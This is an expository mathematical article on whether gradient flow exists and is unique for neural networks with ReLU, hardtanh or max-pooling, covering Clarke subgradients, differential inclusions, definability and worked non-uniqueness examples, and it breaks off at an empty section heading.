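# Gradient flow and gradient descent in neural networks with ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling

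## What makes the loss of a ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling network non-smooth?

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters. Training is the search for parameter values at which the outputs of that function match a set of examples. Networks work in layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of biases, which yields the layer's pre-activations. It then passes every pre-activation through a fixed curve, the activation function. If θ stands for the list of all weights and biases, and f_θ(x) for the output on input x, the training loss over m examples with inputs x_i and targets y_i is an average of errors:

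L(θ) = (1/m) · Σ_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

The function ℓ gives the loss on a single example. The calculations below use the squared loss, which is half the squared distance between output and target. It is the most common choice in theoretical work.

The gradient ∇L(θ) lists the partial derivatives of L with respect to all the parameters, and it points in the direction of steepest increase. Gradient descent (GD) steps the other way: it replaces θ by θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, and repeats. If η shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows in proportion, the points may settle onto a continuous curve, the gradient flow. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, define the flow at time t as the limit, as η goes to zero, of the GD iterate at step t/η, with the proviso that this limit exists. For a well-behaved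 loss the curve solves the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ)

Theorists like this equation because it lets them use calculus instead of tracking separate steps. For example, the chain rule gives dL/dt = −‖∇L(θ)‖² along the curve, so the loss can never rise. But both the equation and this proof require the loss to have a gradient at every point on the curve.

Two grades of smoothness matter for the loss L(θ). The loss is continuously differentiable if its gradient exists everywhere and changes continuously with θ. It also has a Lipschitz gradient if, for some constant β, ‖∇L(θ) − ∇L(θ′)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ′‖ for all θ and θ′. The gradient is locally Lipschitz if every point has a neighbourhood where this bound holds for some β, which can differ between points. The function |x|^(4/3) is continuously differentiable, but its gradient is not locally Lipschitz because the slope changes at an unbounded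 rate near x = 0.

### Three components with kinks

The rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(u, 0), leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. Its slope is 0 for u < 0 and 1 for u > 0, so it has a kink at u = 0, a point where the function is continuous but its derivative jumps. Hardtanh clips its input to the range from −1 to 1 and has a kink at each limit. Max-pooling, common in image networks, replaces a group of neighbouring values with the largest of them. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the largest value and 0 with respect to the others, so it jumps when a different value becomes the largest.

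Two identities turn the second and third components into the first:

hardtanh(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b)

When x is below −1, both ReLUs in the first identity output 0, leaving −1. Between −1 and 1 only the first ReLU is active, and the result is x. Above 1 both are active and their x terms cancel, leaving 1. The second identity can be applied repeatedly to larger groups, since the maximum of four numbers is the larger of two pairwise maxima. A network with hardtanh or max-pooling is therefore a ReLU network with some extra units whose weights stay fixed, so it is enough to study ReLU.

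In the convolutional networks that Cohen and colleagues trained, a 2×2 max-pool follows the ReLU, so all four values in a patch can be zero, and this tie persists when the parameters change slightly. The tie creates no kink because the output stays at zero. Since max(ReLU(a), ReLU(b)) equals ReLU(max(a, b)), one can always pool first and look for ties among the pre-activations.

### Activation patterns and cells

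With the dataset fixed, the loss is a function of the parameters θ, and kinks in the activation function become kinks in the loss. At each θ, the activation pattern records which units are on and which are off for every training example, and which entries are largest in every pool. For a ReLU network with N hidden units and m examples, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025), in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, write this pattern as an N × m table of zeros and ones. A cell is a region of parameter space on which the pattern does not change.

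The loss is smooth inside each cell. A unit that is on acts as the identity and a unit that is off acts as multiplication by zero, so the network is a composition of affine maps. Alexandr and Montúfar recall that the output is then multilinear in the parameters, with degree equal to the number of layers. Each term is a product of weights along a path through the active units, possibly starting from a bias. The squared loss averages squared errors, so it is a polynomial of degree at most twice the number of layers. Over the whole parameter space, the loss is piecewise polynomial, with one such polynomial on each cell.

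The regions of parameter space where the loss is smooth can be very small. Cohen and colleagues trained one of their networks, which has two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs, on 5,000 small colour images. Its activation pattern has 400 × 5,000 = 2,000,000 entries, one for each hidden unit and image, which is about three times its 656,810 parameters. Each entry has a surface in parameter space where that unit's pre-activation on that image is exactly zero.

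Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *The Multilinear Structure of ReLU Networks*, separate these surfaces from the cells by recording each pre-activation as positive, negative or zero. A cell is an open set on which no pre-activation is zero, and the remaining points form a closed boundary set. Alexandr and Montúfar count zero as off, so their regions fill the whole space and include some of their own edges. Open cells are convenient here because the loss is smooth at every point in them.

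The gradient of the loss can jump at the boundary between two smooth pieces, as a network with two parameters shows. Take a single hidden unit, f(x) = v · ReLU(w·x), and one training example with input 1 and target 1. For w < 0 the output is 0 and the loss is the constant 1/2. For w > 0 the loss is (1/2)(vw − 1)², with partial derivatives v(vw − 1) in w and w(vw − 1) in v. As w falls to 0 the loss tends to 1/2, so the loss is continuous at the boundary. The gradient tends to (0, 0) from the left and (−v, 0) from the right, so it jumps unless v = 0.

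In general, when a path crosses the surface where one pre-activation z is zero, the gradient gains or loses one term, the derivative of the loss with respect to that unit's output multiplied by ∇z. This term is zero if nothing downstream depends on the unit, as with v = 0 above. Since ∇z is perpendicular to the surface, the gradient changes only in that direction, and slopes along the surface agree on both sides. The term also has a factor of 1/m, because the loss is an average over m examples and only one has switched. Each kink therefore tends to be slight when the dataset is large, but there are many of them.

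### The smallest case

Freezing v at 1 leaves a loss with one parameter:

L(w) = (1/2)(ReLU(w) − 1)²

L has its minimum at w = 1, where the output equals the target. For w < 0 the unit outputs 0, so L stays at 1/2 and its slope is 0. For w > 0 the slope is w − 1, which tends to −1 as w falls to zero. The slope therefore jumps from 0 to −1 at w = 0, so L has no derivative there.

The direction of the jump in slope matters because optimisation theory has long had tools for kinks that bend upwards, such as that of |x|. Expanding the square gives L(w) = 1/2 − ReLU(w) + (1/2)ReLU(w)², so near zero the loss behaves like −ReLU(w), whose kink bends downwards. *Deep Learning as the Disciplined Construction of Tame Objects* (Bareilles, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) identifies exactly this function as the source of difficulty. Optimisation theory also has a series of progressively weaker substitutes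 for convexity, but at zero −ReLU satisfies none of those the paper lists. A network can therefore fall outside the standard theory even if it is shallow and narrow and its data are simple.

The most widely used replacement for the missing derivative goes back to Frank Clarke's work in 1975. The Clarke subdifferential of L at θ is the convex hull (the set of all weighted averages) of the limits of gradients along sequences of points that converge to θ and at which L is differentiable. Its elements are called Clarke subgradients. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) gives this definition and an equivalent one through directional slopes. Where L is continuously differentiable, the set contains only the ordinary gradient.

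For the one-parameter loss, sequences that approach w = 0 from the left have gradient limit 0, and sequences from the right have limit −1. A sequence that alternates between the two sides has no limit and adds nothing. The convex hull of 0 and −1 is the interval from −1 to 0, so that

∂L(0) = [−1, 0]

The definition through directional slopes gives the same answer. For each direction, it takes the steepest rate at which L increases near the point, which is 0 going right and 1 going left. It then includes every number g that satisfies both g ≤ 0 and −g ≤ 1, which gives the interval [−1, 0]. Because this interval contains zero, w = 0 is a critical point in Clarke's sense, although it is not a minimum because L falls immediately to its right.

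### Why zero volume does not settle the matter

The kinks in a network loss have zero volume if the loss is pieced together continuously from polynomials. Such a loss is locally Lipschitz, meaning that its values change at a bounded rate near each point. By Rademacher's theorem, a locally Lipschitz function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Laurent and von Brecht also prove directly that the boundary set of their cells has zero volume. If the initial parameters are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, training therefore starts inside a cell with probability one.

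Gradient flow traces a curve, and in a space of two or more dimensions a curve also has zero volume, so a property that holds at almost all points may fail along a particular curve. When a curve crosses the boundary between two cells, its velocity usually jumps, which gives the curve a corner. It is then no longer a solution in the textbook sense, which requires a derivative at every moment. But the crossing lasts only an instant, and a slightly weaker definition of a solution would allow it.

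A curve can also reach a kink and stay there. Changing the target in the one-parameter example from 1 to −1 gives the loss (1/2)(ReLU(w) + 1)², whose slope jumps from 0 to 1 as w increases through zero. Starting from w = 1, the flow follows dw/dt = −(w + 1). The solution is w = 2e^(−t) − 1, which reaches zero at time ln 2, about 0.69. The loss is flat to the left of zero, so w stays at the kink. If the network has other parameters that are still changing, the rest of the curve lies inside the zero-volume set.

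Laurent and von Brecht found a setting in which the boundary set matters even though it has no volume. They replaced the squared loss with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)) for targets y of 1 or −1, which is piecewise linear. Inside a cell, the training loss is then linear in each parameter separately, so its second derivative in each parameter is zero and the loss is harmonic. A harmonic function cannot have a local minimum inside an open region unless it is constant there. Every local minimum therefore lies on the boundary set or in a cell where the loss is constant. They conclude that non-differentiable minima are "not technicalities or pathologies". The result does not carry over to the squared loss, which can have an ordinary minimum inside a cell, as w = 1 in the first example shows.

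### The two theorems on differential equations

Mathematicians normally use one of two classical theorems to show that an equation dy/dt = F(y) has a solution from a given starting point. Peano's theorem guarantees at least one solution, at least for a short time, if F is continuous. If F is locally Lipschitz, the Picard–Lindelöf theorem guarantees exactly one, again for a short time. Blondel and Roulet state a version with a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space, in which case the unique solution lasts over the entire time interval. For gradient flow, F is −∇L, so a solution exists if the loss L is continuously differentiable, and it is unique if ∇L is locally Lipschitz.

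A continuously differentiable loss can have more than one gradient flow from the same starting point if its gradient is not locally Lipschitz. For example, the loss −(3/4)|y|^(4/3) has the gradient flow dy/dt = y^(1/3). Starting from y = 0, one solution stays at zero forever and another is y = (2t/3)^(3/2). Cohen and colleagues write that a continuously differentiable training objective guarantees a unique gradient flow, which is slightly too strong. This doesn't affect their experiments, because all the smooth activation functions they used have locally Lipschitz derivatives.

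With ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling, the hypotheses of both theorems fail at the same place. In the one-parameter example with target 1, the velocity −dL/dw is 0 to the left of w = 0 and tends to 1 as w approaches 0 from the right, so no value at w = 0 can make it continuous, let alone Lipschitz. Carathéodory's theorem, a third classical result, allows F to jump at particular times but requires it to be continuous in y, and here F jumps at particular values of y.

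The theorems give only sufficient conditions, so a gradient flow equation can violate them and still have one solution from nearly every starting point. But the one-parameter example has several solutions starting from w = 0, and *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) reports non-uniqueness even with one hidden layer.

Averaging the loss over a continuous range of inputs, instead of a finite list, can smooth out the kinks. For example, the average of ReLU(w − s) over s between 0 and 1 is w²/2 for w in that range, which has no kink. For training with ReLU, *Existence, uniqueness, and convergence rates for gradient flows* (2021) proves that the gradient components belonging to non-degenerate neurons are locally Lipschitz, so the Picard–Lindelöf theorem covers those components. For a degenerate neuron, one whose incoming weights and bias are all zero, the corresponding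 components of the generalised gradient are zero. In practice, networks are trained on finite datasets, where this smoothing does not occur.

### Components that avoid the problem

Many standard components have no kinks. Average pooling, which replaces a group of values with their mean, is linear. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which hardtanh approximates with straight line segments, has derivatives of every order. So do softplus and the Gaussian error linear unit (GELU), which resemble a ReLU with a rounded corner.

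| Component | Formula | First derivative | Classical theorems that apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(u, 0) | jumps at 0 | neither |
| Hardtanh | u clipped to [−1, 1] | jumps at −1 and 1 | neither |
| Max-pooling | largest of a group | jumps at ties | neither |
| Squared ReLU | max(u, 0)² | continuous and Lipschitz | both |
| ELU | u if u > 0, otherwise e^u − 1 | continuous and Lipschitz | both |
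| Softplus | log(1 + e^u) | smooth | both |
| Tanh | tanh(u) | smooth | both |
| GELU | (u/2)(1 + erf(u/√2)) | smooth | both |
| Average pooling | mean of a group | constant | both |

The last column assumes that everything else in the network is smooth, including the function ℓ that scores the examples. The squared loss is smooth, unlike the hinge loss.

Squared ReLU and the exponential linear unit (ELU) fall between smooth activations and ReLU. The derivative of max(u, 0)² is 2·max(u, 0), which is continuous and changes at a rate of at most 2. The second derivative jumps from 0 to 2 at zero. With squared ReLU, the loss in the one-parameter example becomes (1/2)(ReLU(w)² − 1)², whose slope for w > 0 is 2w(w² − 1). This slope tends to 0 as w approaches 0, so it matches the zero slope of the flat piece. Gradient flow then exists and is unique, although the curvature of the loss still changes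 abruptly from cell to cell.

Replacing ReLU with a very close smooth approximation helps less than the table suggests, and the approximation can be almost as troublesome in practice as ReLU itself. The function γ·log(1 + e^(u/γ)) is softplus with an adjustable width γ, and it never exceeds ReLU by more than γ·log 2. Its second derivative at u = 0 is 1/(4γ). Both theorems apply for every positive γ, but as γ shrinks, the Lipschitz constant of the gradient grows without limit, and so does the factor by which the distance between two nearby solutions may grow.

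A single component with a kink is enough to make the loss non-smooth. Cohen and colleagues varied the architecture across eleven small networks. Their convolutional network with tanh and max-pooling has a non-smooth loss because of the pooling, and the one with ReLU and average pooling has one because of the ReLU. Six of the eleven networks have at least one component with a kink, and the classical theorems hold for the other five.

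## Does gradient flow still exist when the gradient jumps?

Gradient flow still exists if the equation gives every kink a set of allowed velocities instead of a single one. The new equation is

dθ/dt ∈ −∂L(θ(t)) for almost every t

where ∂L is the Clarke subdifferential. An equation like this, with a set on the right-hand side, is a differential inclusion. Inside a cell the set contains only the gradient, so the equation changes only on the kinks.

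"Almost every" means that the condition may fail at a set of times whose total length is zero, so a path can have a corner where it crosses a kink. Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, also require a solution to be absolutely continuous, which means that its position at time t equals its starting point plus the integral of its velocity. Ordinary continuity would be too weak, because a continuous path such as the Cantor function can have zero velocity at almost every time and still get from 0 to 1.

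Under this definition, the path from the previous section that got stuck at w = 0 when the target was −1 is a solution. The slopes on the two sides of that kink are 0 and 1, so the allowed velocities there range from −1 to 0. This range includes 0, so the path can stay at w = 0.

### The existence theorem

The theorem that replaces Peano's comes from Jean-Pierre Aubin and Arrigo Cellina's 1984 monograph *Differential Inclusions*. *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning* (Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues, 2026) gives the following version. Suppose Γ assigns a nonempty, compact and convex set of vectors to each point of parameter space, is locally bounded, and has a closed graph. Then from every starting point there is an absolutely continuous path θ(t), defined for at least a short time, that satisfies dθ/dt ∈ −Γ(θ(t)) for almost every t.

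The Clarke subdifferential of a locally Lipschitz loss has all of these properties. The Lipschitz constant near a point bounds every gradient there, which makes the sets compact and locally bounded. They are nonempty because the loss is differentiable at points arbitrarily close to any given point, and a bounded sequence of gradients has a convergent subsequence. They are convex by definition. The graph is closed, meaning that if θ_k tends to θ and subgradients g_k at θ_k tend to g, then g is a subgradient at θ. The theorem doesn't require the gradient to be continuous, so it covers every ReLU, hardtanh or max-pooling network with a locally Lipschitz loss on each example.

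Existence can fail if the set of allowed velocities is not convex. One example is a single unit f(x) = ReLU(w·x) trained on inputs 1 and −1, both with target −1. The slope of the loss tends to 1/2 as w falls to zero and to −1/2 as w rises to zero, so the flow pushes w towards zero from both sides. If the only velocities allowed at w = 0 were the one-sided limits −1/2 and 1/2, a path that reached zero could neither stay there nor leave. Taking the convex hull of these limits also allows zero velocity, so the path can stay at w = 0.

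The same thing happens in the proof that solutions exist. As *Multiflows* (2019) explains, Aleksei Filippov adapted the classical argument for ordinary differential equations, in which increasingly accurate approximate solutions converge to an exact one. An approximate solution may zigzag across a kink with velocities 1/2 and −1/2. As the zigzags shrink, the paths converge to one whose velocity is an average of the two, so the set of allowed velocities must contain these averages.

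The theorem is local, meaning it guarantees a solution only for some initial stretch of time, because even a smooth equation can have a solution that goes to infinity in finite time. For example, the loss −y³/3 gives dy/dt = y², and the solution from y = 1 is 1/(1 − t), which blows up at t = 1. *Stochastic proximal subgradient descent oscillates in the vicinity of its accumulation set* (2021) quotes a version of the theorem with an additional bound involving a constant C. The usual bound of this type lets the speed grow at most in proportion to 1 + ‖θ‖. That is too strict for a network with two trained layers, where the gradient of the squared loss can grow like the cube of the weights. Proving that a solution exists for all time needs a different argument, which uses the fact that the loss falls along the path.

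### Crossing, sliding and splitting

Consider a point on a single kink surface, away from any other kinks. The surface is where the pre-activation z of one unit on one example equals zero, so the unit is off on one side and on on the other. Let v₋ be the speed of the off-side flow perpendicular to the surface, measured at the surface and counted as positive if it points towards the on side. Let v₊ be the same quantity for the on-side flow. If neither is zero, their signs determine what happens:

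| v₋ (off side) | v₊ (on side) | Behaviour at the surface |
|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | the path crosses and the unit switches on |
| negative | negative | the path crosses and the unit switches off |
| positive | negative | the path slides along the surface |
| negative | positive | the path can leave on either side |

When both flows point towards the surface, a path that arrives there cannot get off it. Its velocity must then be an average of the two one-sided velocities, with weight λ on the on side and 1 − λ on the off side. To stay on the surface it needs a perpendicular speed of zero:

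λv₊ + (1 − λ)v₋ = 0, so λ = v₋/(v₋ − v₊)

Because v₋ is positive and v₊ is negative, λ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The path's velocity along the surface does not depend on λ, because the two gradients differ only in the direction perpendicular to the surface.

When the flows on both sides of the surface point away from it, a path that starts on the surface can leave on either side. It can also stay for a while, since the formula again gives a weight between 0 and 1. The same starting point therefore has several solutions.

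For a ReLU unit, one sign tells us which of these cases are possible. Let δ be the derivative of the loss on that example with respect to the unit's output. In a network with one hidden layer and a single output, δ is the loss derivative at the network's output times the unit's outgoing weight. In a deeper network it is the sum of such products over all the routes from the unit to the output. Switching the unit on adds (δ/m)∇z to the gradient, where m is the number of examples, so

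v₊ = v₋ − (δ/m)‖∇z‖

If δ is positive, the kink is convex, like that of |x|, and v₊ is smaller than v₋, so the path can cross or slide but cannot split. If δ is negative, the kink is concave, and the path can cross or split but cannot slide. With the squared loss, the derivative at the output is the output minus the target. A unit with a positive outgoing weight therefore has a convex kink on examples where the network's output is too high and a concave one where it is too low. The same rule applies to max-pooling, with z as the difference between the two tied values, and to the lower limit of hardtanh. It reverses at hardtanh's upper limit because the slope there drops from 1 to 0.

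Sliding requires the off-side speed v₋ to lie between 0 and (δ/m)‖∇z‖, a range that narrows as the dataset grows. On a large dataset, the flow therefore usually crosses an isolated kink, unless its perpendicular speed is close to zero.

### A path that slides

A unit with two incoming weights is enough to produce sliding with motion along the surface. Let f(x) = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), and take two examples: input (1, 0) with target −1, and input (1, 1) with target 1. The loss is

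L(w) = (1/4)(ReLU(w₁) + 1)² + (1/4)(ReLU(w₁ + w₂) − 1)²

The first example puts a kink at w₁ = 0 and pushes w₁ down whenever it turns the unit on. The second pushes w₁ and w₂ up equally as long as their sum is between 0 and 1. On the kink, with w₂ between 0 and 1, the off-side speed is v₋ = (1 − w₂)/2 and the on-side speed is v₊ = −w₂/2. Since v₋ is positive and v₊ is negative, the path slides along the kink with λ = 1 − w₂, and w₂ obeys dw₂/dt = (1 − w₂)/2. Starting from w₂ = 1/2, this gives w₂ = 1 − (1/2)e^(−t/2), so the path approaches (0, 1), where the loss reaches its minimum of 1/4.

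The weight λ acts as the derivative of ReLU at zero, and here it falls steadily from 1/2 towards 0. If that derivative were fixed at a number c, the perpendicular speed on the surface would be (1 − w₂ − c)/2, which is zero only at w₂ = 1 − c. The equation would then have no solution after the path reaches the surface. The theory therefore uses a set of velocities, even though software has to return one number for the derivative.

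Orthogonal training inputs are an exception. *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (Town, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studies this setting and reports an earlier proof by Boursier and colleagues that 0 is the only constant choice of derivative that gives global solutions. The formula for λ explains why. When the inputs are orthogonal, a first-layer unit's pre-activation on one example changes only in response to that example, so it stops changing once the unit is off on that example. Then v₋ is zero, and so is λ. Even the choice 0 fails for the inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) above, which are not orthogonal.

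### Why existence does not ensure descent

For a smooth loss, the chain rule shows that the loss falls along the flow. The existence theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it uses only the shape of the sets of velocities. A path that spends time on kinks could follow subgradients that describe the slope at nearby points but have little to do with how the loss changes along the path.

*Pathological subgradient dynamics* (Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy, 2019) shows that this can happen for a Lipschitz function. The construction starts with a set A of real numbers that takes up part, but not all, of the length of every interval. Let h be the function with h(0) = 0 and slope 1 on A and −1 elsewhere. Both slopes occur arbitrarily close to every point, so the Clarke subdifferential of h is [−1, 1] everywhere.

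They then add a second variable. One instance of their construction is

f(x, y) = −x + 2h(y)

At every point, the subgradients of f are the vectors (−1, s) with s between −2 and 2. None is zero, so f has no critical points. The vector (−1, −2) is always among them, so the straight line (x, y) = (t, 2t) solves the inclusion. If A fills at least three quarters of every interval from 0 to a positive number, then h(2t) is at least t, and f is at least −t + 2t = t along the line. So f grows without bound along a path that satisfies the definition of gradient flow at every moment. Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy can make f increase at any average rate by changing the constants.

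Their next example starts from the function xy + Mh(y). When M is large enough, (y, −x) is a subgradient at every point of a square around the origin, and following minus this vector rotates the point (x, y) about the origin. Each circle still passes through critical points, all of which lie on the line y = 0. To avoid them, they add two copies of the function, each with its own pair of variables, and run the two rotations a quarter turn apart. At least one copy is then always away from its critical line, so the combined path is periodic and never meets a critical point. The subgradient method with discrete steps also fails on a damped version of this function. The steps shrink in the standard way (their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite) and the iterates stay bounded, but they do not accumulate at any critical point.

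These functions are typical in one mathematical sense. Daniilidis and Drusvyatskiy recall that a generic Lipschitz function has a subdifferential that is as large as possible at every point. Some property specific to network losses has to rule this out.

### Definable and path-differentiable losses

Definability is the property that does so. A function is definable, or tame, if its graph belongs to an o-minimal structure, which is a collection of subsets of ℝ, ℝ², ℝ³ and so on. The collection contains the solution set of every polynomial equation and is closed under finite unions, finite intersections, complements, products and projections. Its subsets of the line are exactly the finite unions of intervals and points.

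The condition on subsets of the line excludes the construction above. If h were definable, the set where its slope is 1 would be definable too, and hence a finite union of intervals and points. Such a set either contains an interval or has zero length, whereas A takes up part of the length of every interval, but never all of it.

Piecewise polynomials are definable in the simplest of these structures, which covers ReLU, hardtanh and max-pooling with the squared loss. Alex Wilkie proved in 1996 that another structure also contains the exponential function, which makes tanh, softplus and the logistic loss definable too. According to Bareilles and colleagues, GELU needs a still larger structure. Compositions of functions definable in the same structure are also definable in it, so a network built from such functions is definable at any depth. The flow may not be definable, however, because solutions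 of differential equations can fall outside the structure that contains the equation, as Bareilles and colleagues point out.

What the flow needs from definability is a chain rule. Bolte and Pauwels call a locally Lipschitz function path-differentiable if, along every absolutely continuous path,

dL(θ(t))/dt = ⟨g, dθ/dt⟩ for every g in ∂L(θ(t)), at almost every t

The brackets denote the inner product. Because the condition must hold for every subgradient at θ(t), all of them must give the same rate of change. Michel Valadier had introduced the same class in 1989 under the name *fonctions saines* (healthy functions). It includes the convex functions, the concave functions and all locally Lipschitz definable functions.

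Davis, Drusvyatskiy and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic subgradient method converges on tame functions*, give a proof of the chain rule that covers the definable case. One of their motivating examples is (1 − max{x, 0})², which is just twice (1/2)(ReLU(w) − 1)², the previous section's one-parameter loss with target 1. The proof has two parts:

- Parameter space splits into finitely many smooth pieces, called strata, on each of which the loss is smooth. For a network these are, roughly, the cells, the kink surfaces between them, the intersections of those surfaces, and so on down. At almost every time, the path moves tangentially to the stratum it is in. A moment at which it doesn't must be isolated from all other visits to that stratum, and there can be only countably many such moments.
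- At any point of a stratum, the subgradients differ from one another only in directions perpendicular to the stratum. On a single kink surface this is the fact that the gradient jumps along ∇z.

A tangential velocity has zero inner product with a perpendicular difference, so every subgradient gives the same rate.

### The energy identity

The chain rule leads to the descent property in two lines. Along a gradient flow, −dθ/dt is itself one of the subgradients at almost every time. Putting it in place of g gives

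dL/dt = −‖dθ/dt‖²

The loss therefore falls at the rate of the squared speed, exactly as in the smooth case. Any other subgradient g must give the same rate, so ‖dθ/dt‖² = −⟨g, dθ/dt⟩, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most ‖g‖·‖dθ/dt‖. Hence the speed is no larger than the length of any subgradient. At almost every time, the flow moves along minus the shortest vector in ∂L(θ). Integrating over time gives the energy identity in the form that Davis and colleagues use:

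L(θ(0)) − L(θ(t)) = ∫₀ᵗ dist(0, ∂L(θ(s)))² ds

Here dist(0, ∂L) is the length of the shortest subgradient. If the path starts at a point that is not critical in Clarke's sense, the loss immediately begins to fall. Their convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent relies on this fact.

The sliding path above fits this description. On the surface w₁ = 0, the subgradients are the vectors with first entry between −(1 − w₂)/2 and w₂/2 and second entry −(1 − w₂)/2. The shortest is (0, −(1 − w₂)/2), and its negative is the sliding velocity we found from λ. The shortest-vector rule still applies where several kink surfaces meet, although the two-sided classification does not.

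The inclusion permits many velocities at a kink, but a path that stays on the kink for any length of time uses only one of them. Several solutions can still exist, because paths can leave a kink at different times or on different sides.

### From a short time to all time

The energy identity also settles global existence. Lezane and colleagues give the argument for losses that are twice continuously differentiable, but what it needs is the descent identity, which network losses with kinks also satisfy. Suppose that a solution could not continue beyond some finite time T. The integral of the squared speed up to T is at most L(θ(0)) − inf L, which is finite because the squared loss cannot go below zero. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for any times s < t before T,

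‖θ(t) − θ(s)‖ ≤ √(t − s) · √(L(θ(0)) − inf L)

The positions therefore converge to a limit as t approaches T. The local theorem gives a new piece of path starting from that limit, which contradicts the assumption. So every gradient flow of such a network can continue for all time. The weights may grow without bound, but their distance from their starting point grows no faster than the square root of time.

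Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, state that gradient flow has a solution for all time in two-layer networks when only the hidden layer is trained. Their guarantees hold for every solution, so they do not depend on the solution being unique. Kumar and Haupt (2024), in *Directional Convergence Near Small Initializations and Saddles in Two-Homogeneous Neural Networks*, instead assume a starting direction from which a related differential inclusion has a unique solution.

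### What stays constant along the flow

Some quantities do not change at all during the flow, and kinks do not disturb them. Take a ReLU unit, multiply its incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number. The network's output stays the same, so the gradient is perpendicular to this change of parameters. If w is the vector of incoming weights and bias, and a the vector of outgoing weights, then

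⟨w, ∂L/∂w⟩ = ⟨a, ∂L/∂a⟩

wherever the gradient exists. The equation survives limits and averages, so every Clarke subgradient satisfies it too. It follows that ‖w‖² − ‖a‖² has derivative zero along the flow. Nurisso, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Topology and Geometry of the Learning Space of ReLU Networks*, state this law for feed-forward networks with any pattern of connections: at each hidden unit, the sum of squared incoming weights minus the sum of squared outgoing weights keeps its initial value. The loss must depend on the parameters only through the network's output, which excludes weight decay.

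This balance limits which weights training can reach. Town and colleagues start with ‖w‖ = |a| for every unit. This equality then holds throughout training, and no outgoing weight changes sign. Nurisso and colleagues recall that in shallow networks, some initial balances confine the flow to one of several disconnected regions, so it cannot reach an optimum in another.

The two-parameter network from the previous section, f(x) = a·ReLU(w·x) with input 1 and target 1, shows the effect (the outgoing weight is now written a). If the flow starts at w = 1 and a = −2, the conserved quantity w² − a² is −3. To fit the target, a would have to become positive and so pass through zero, where w² − a² cannot be negative. Instead, w falls to zero while a rises to −√3, and the path stops at the kink. The loss has dropped from 4.5 to 0.5, although other parameter values would bring it to zero.

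## When is the gradient flow trajectory unique?

The existence theorem guarantees at least one gradient flow from every starting point. When the loss has kinks there can be infinitely many, as the one-parameter loss L(w) = (1/2)(ReLU(w) − 1)² already shows. Its subdifferential at w = 0 is [−1, 0], so a path at the kink may have any velocity from 0 to 1. It can stay at zero forever, leave at once along w(t) = 1 − e^(−t), or first wait for any length of time T:

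w(t) = 0 for t ≤ T, and w(t) = 1 − e^(−(t − T)) for t > T

After time T the velocity is e^(−(t − T)). This equals 1 − w, which is minus the slope of the loss, so every choice of T gives a valid solution. At a fixed time t, the possible positions fill the interval from 0 to 1 − e^(−t). The loss tends to zero on every path that eventually leaves w = 0 and stays at 1/2 on the path that never leaves.

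The properties that guarantee descent do not single out one of these paths. The energy identity holds on all of them. The shortest subgradient at the kink is zero, so a path that waits there follows the shortest-vector rule. A path that leaves at once also follows it, because the rule applies only at almost every time and the path is at the kink for a single instant. Definability does not guarantee uniqueness either, since this loss is piecewise polynomial and therefore definable.

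### Smoothing the kink selects a solution

Replacing ReLU with a smooth approximation makes the flow unique, but the limiting flow as the approximation tightens depends on which approximation is used. Weinan E and Stephan Wojtowytsch show this in *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks*, using the network f(x) = a·ReLU(b₁x − b₂), one training example (input 1, target 1) and the risk (f(1) − 1)². Training starts from a = b₁ = b₂ = 1, where the pre-activation z = b₁ − b₂ is zero.

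One solution is constant, so the network learns nothing. It is the limit of the flows for smoothed activations whose derivative at zero is 0. A second solution treats the unit as active and drives the risk to zero, and it is the limit when that derivative is 1. Along this solution, 2a² − z² keeps its initial value of 2 while az tends to 1, so a tends to about 1.17 and z to about 0.86.

The one-parameter loss shows how arbitrary the selection is. Softplus has derivative 1/2 at zero, so a flow with ordinary softplus leaves w = 0 at once, however narrow the rounded corner. Now shift it slightly to the right and use

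γ·log(1 + e^((w − s)/γ)) with s = γ·log(T/γ)

The shift s tends to zero with γ, so this function also converges to ReLU. But its derivative at w = 0 is only about γ/T, and the time the path needs to move away from the kink tends to T. Any waiting time can therefore arise in the limit. Smoothing selects a solution, but which one it selects depends on a detail of the approximation that disappears in the limit, so the selection is not evidence that this solution is the right one.

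### A continuous gradient is not enough

A jump in the gradient is not the only way to lose uniqueness. As the first section noted, a continuous gradient that is not locally Lipschitz can have the same effect. A second example makes the mechanism easy to see:

L(x) = −(2/3)|x|^(3/2)

For x ≥ 0 the flow is dx/dt = √x, and starting from zero, both x = 0 and x = t²/4 are solutions.

Travel times show why uniqueness can fail. Under this flow, getting from a small ε to 1 takes time 2(1 − √ε), which stays below 2 as ε approaches zero. If the gradient were Lipschitz with constant β, the speed at x would be at most βx, and the same trip would take at least (1/β)·log(1/ε). That bound grows without limit as ε shrinks, so a path that starts exactly at the critical point could never leave it. At the ReLU kink, as with √x, the travel time stays bounded. In the one-parameter example, getting from ε to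 1/2 takes time log(2(1 − ε)), which tends to log 2. Two starting points on either side of zero end up far apart after a fixed time, no matter how close together they were.

### Convex and weakly convex losses

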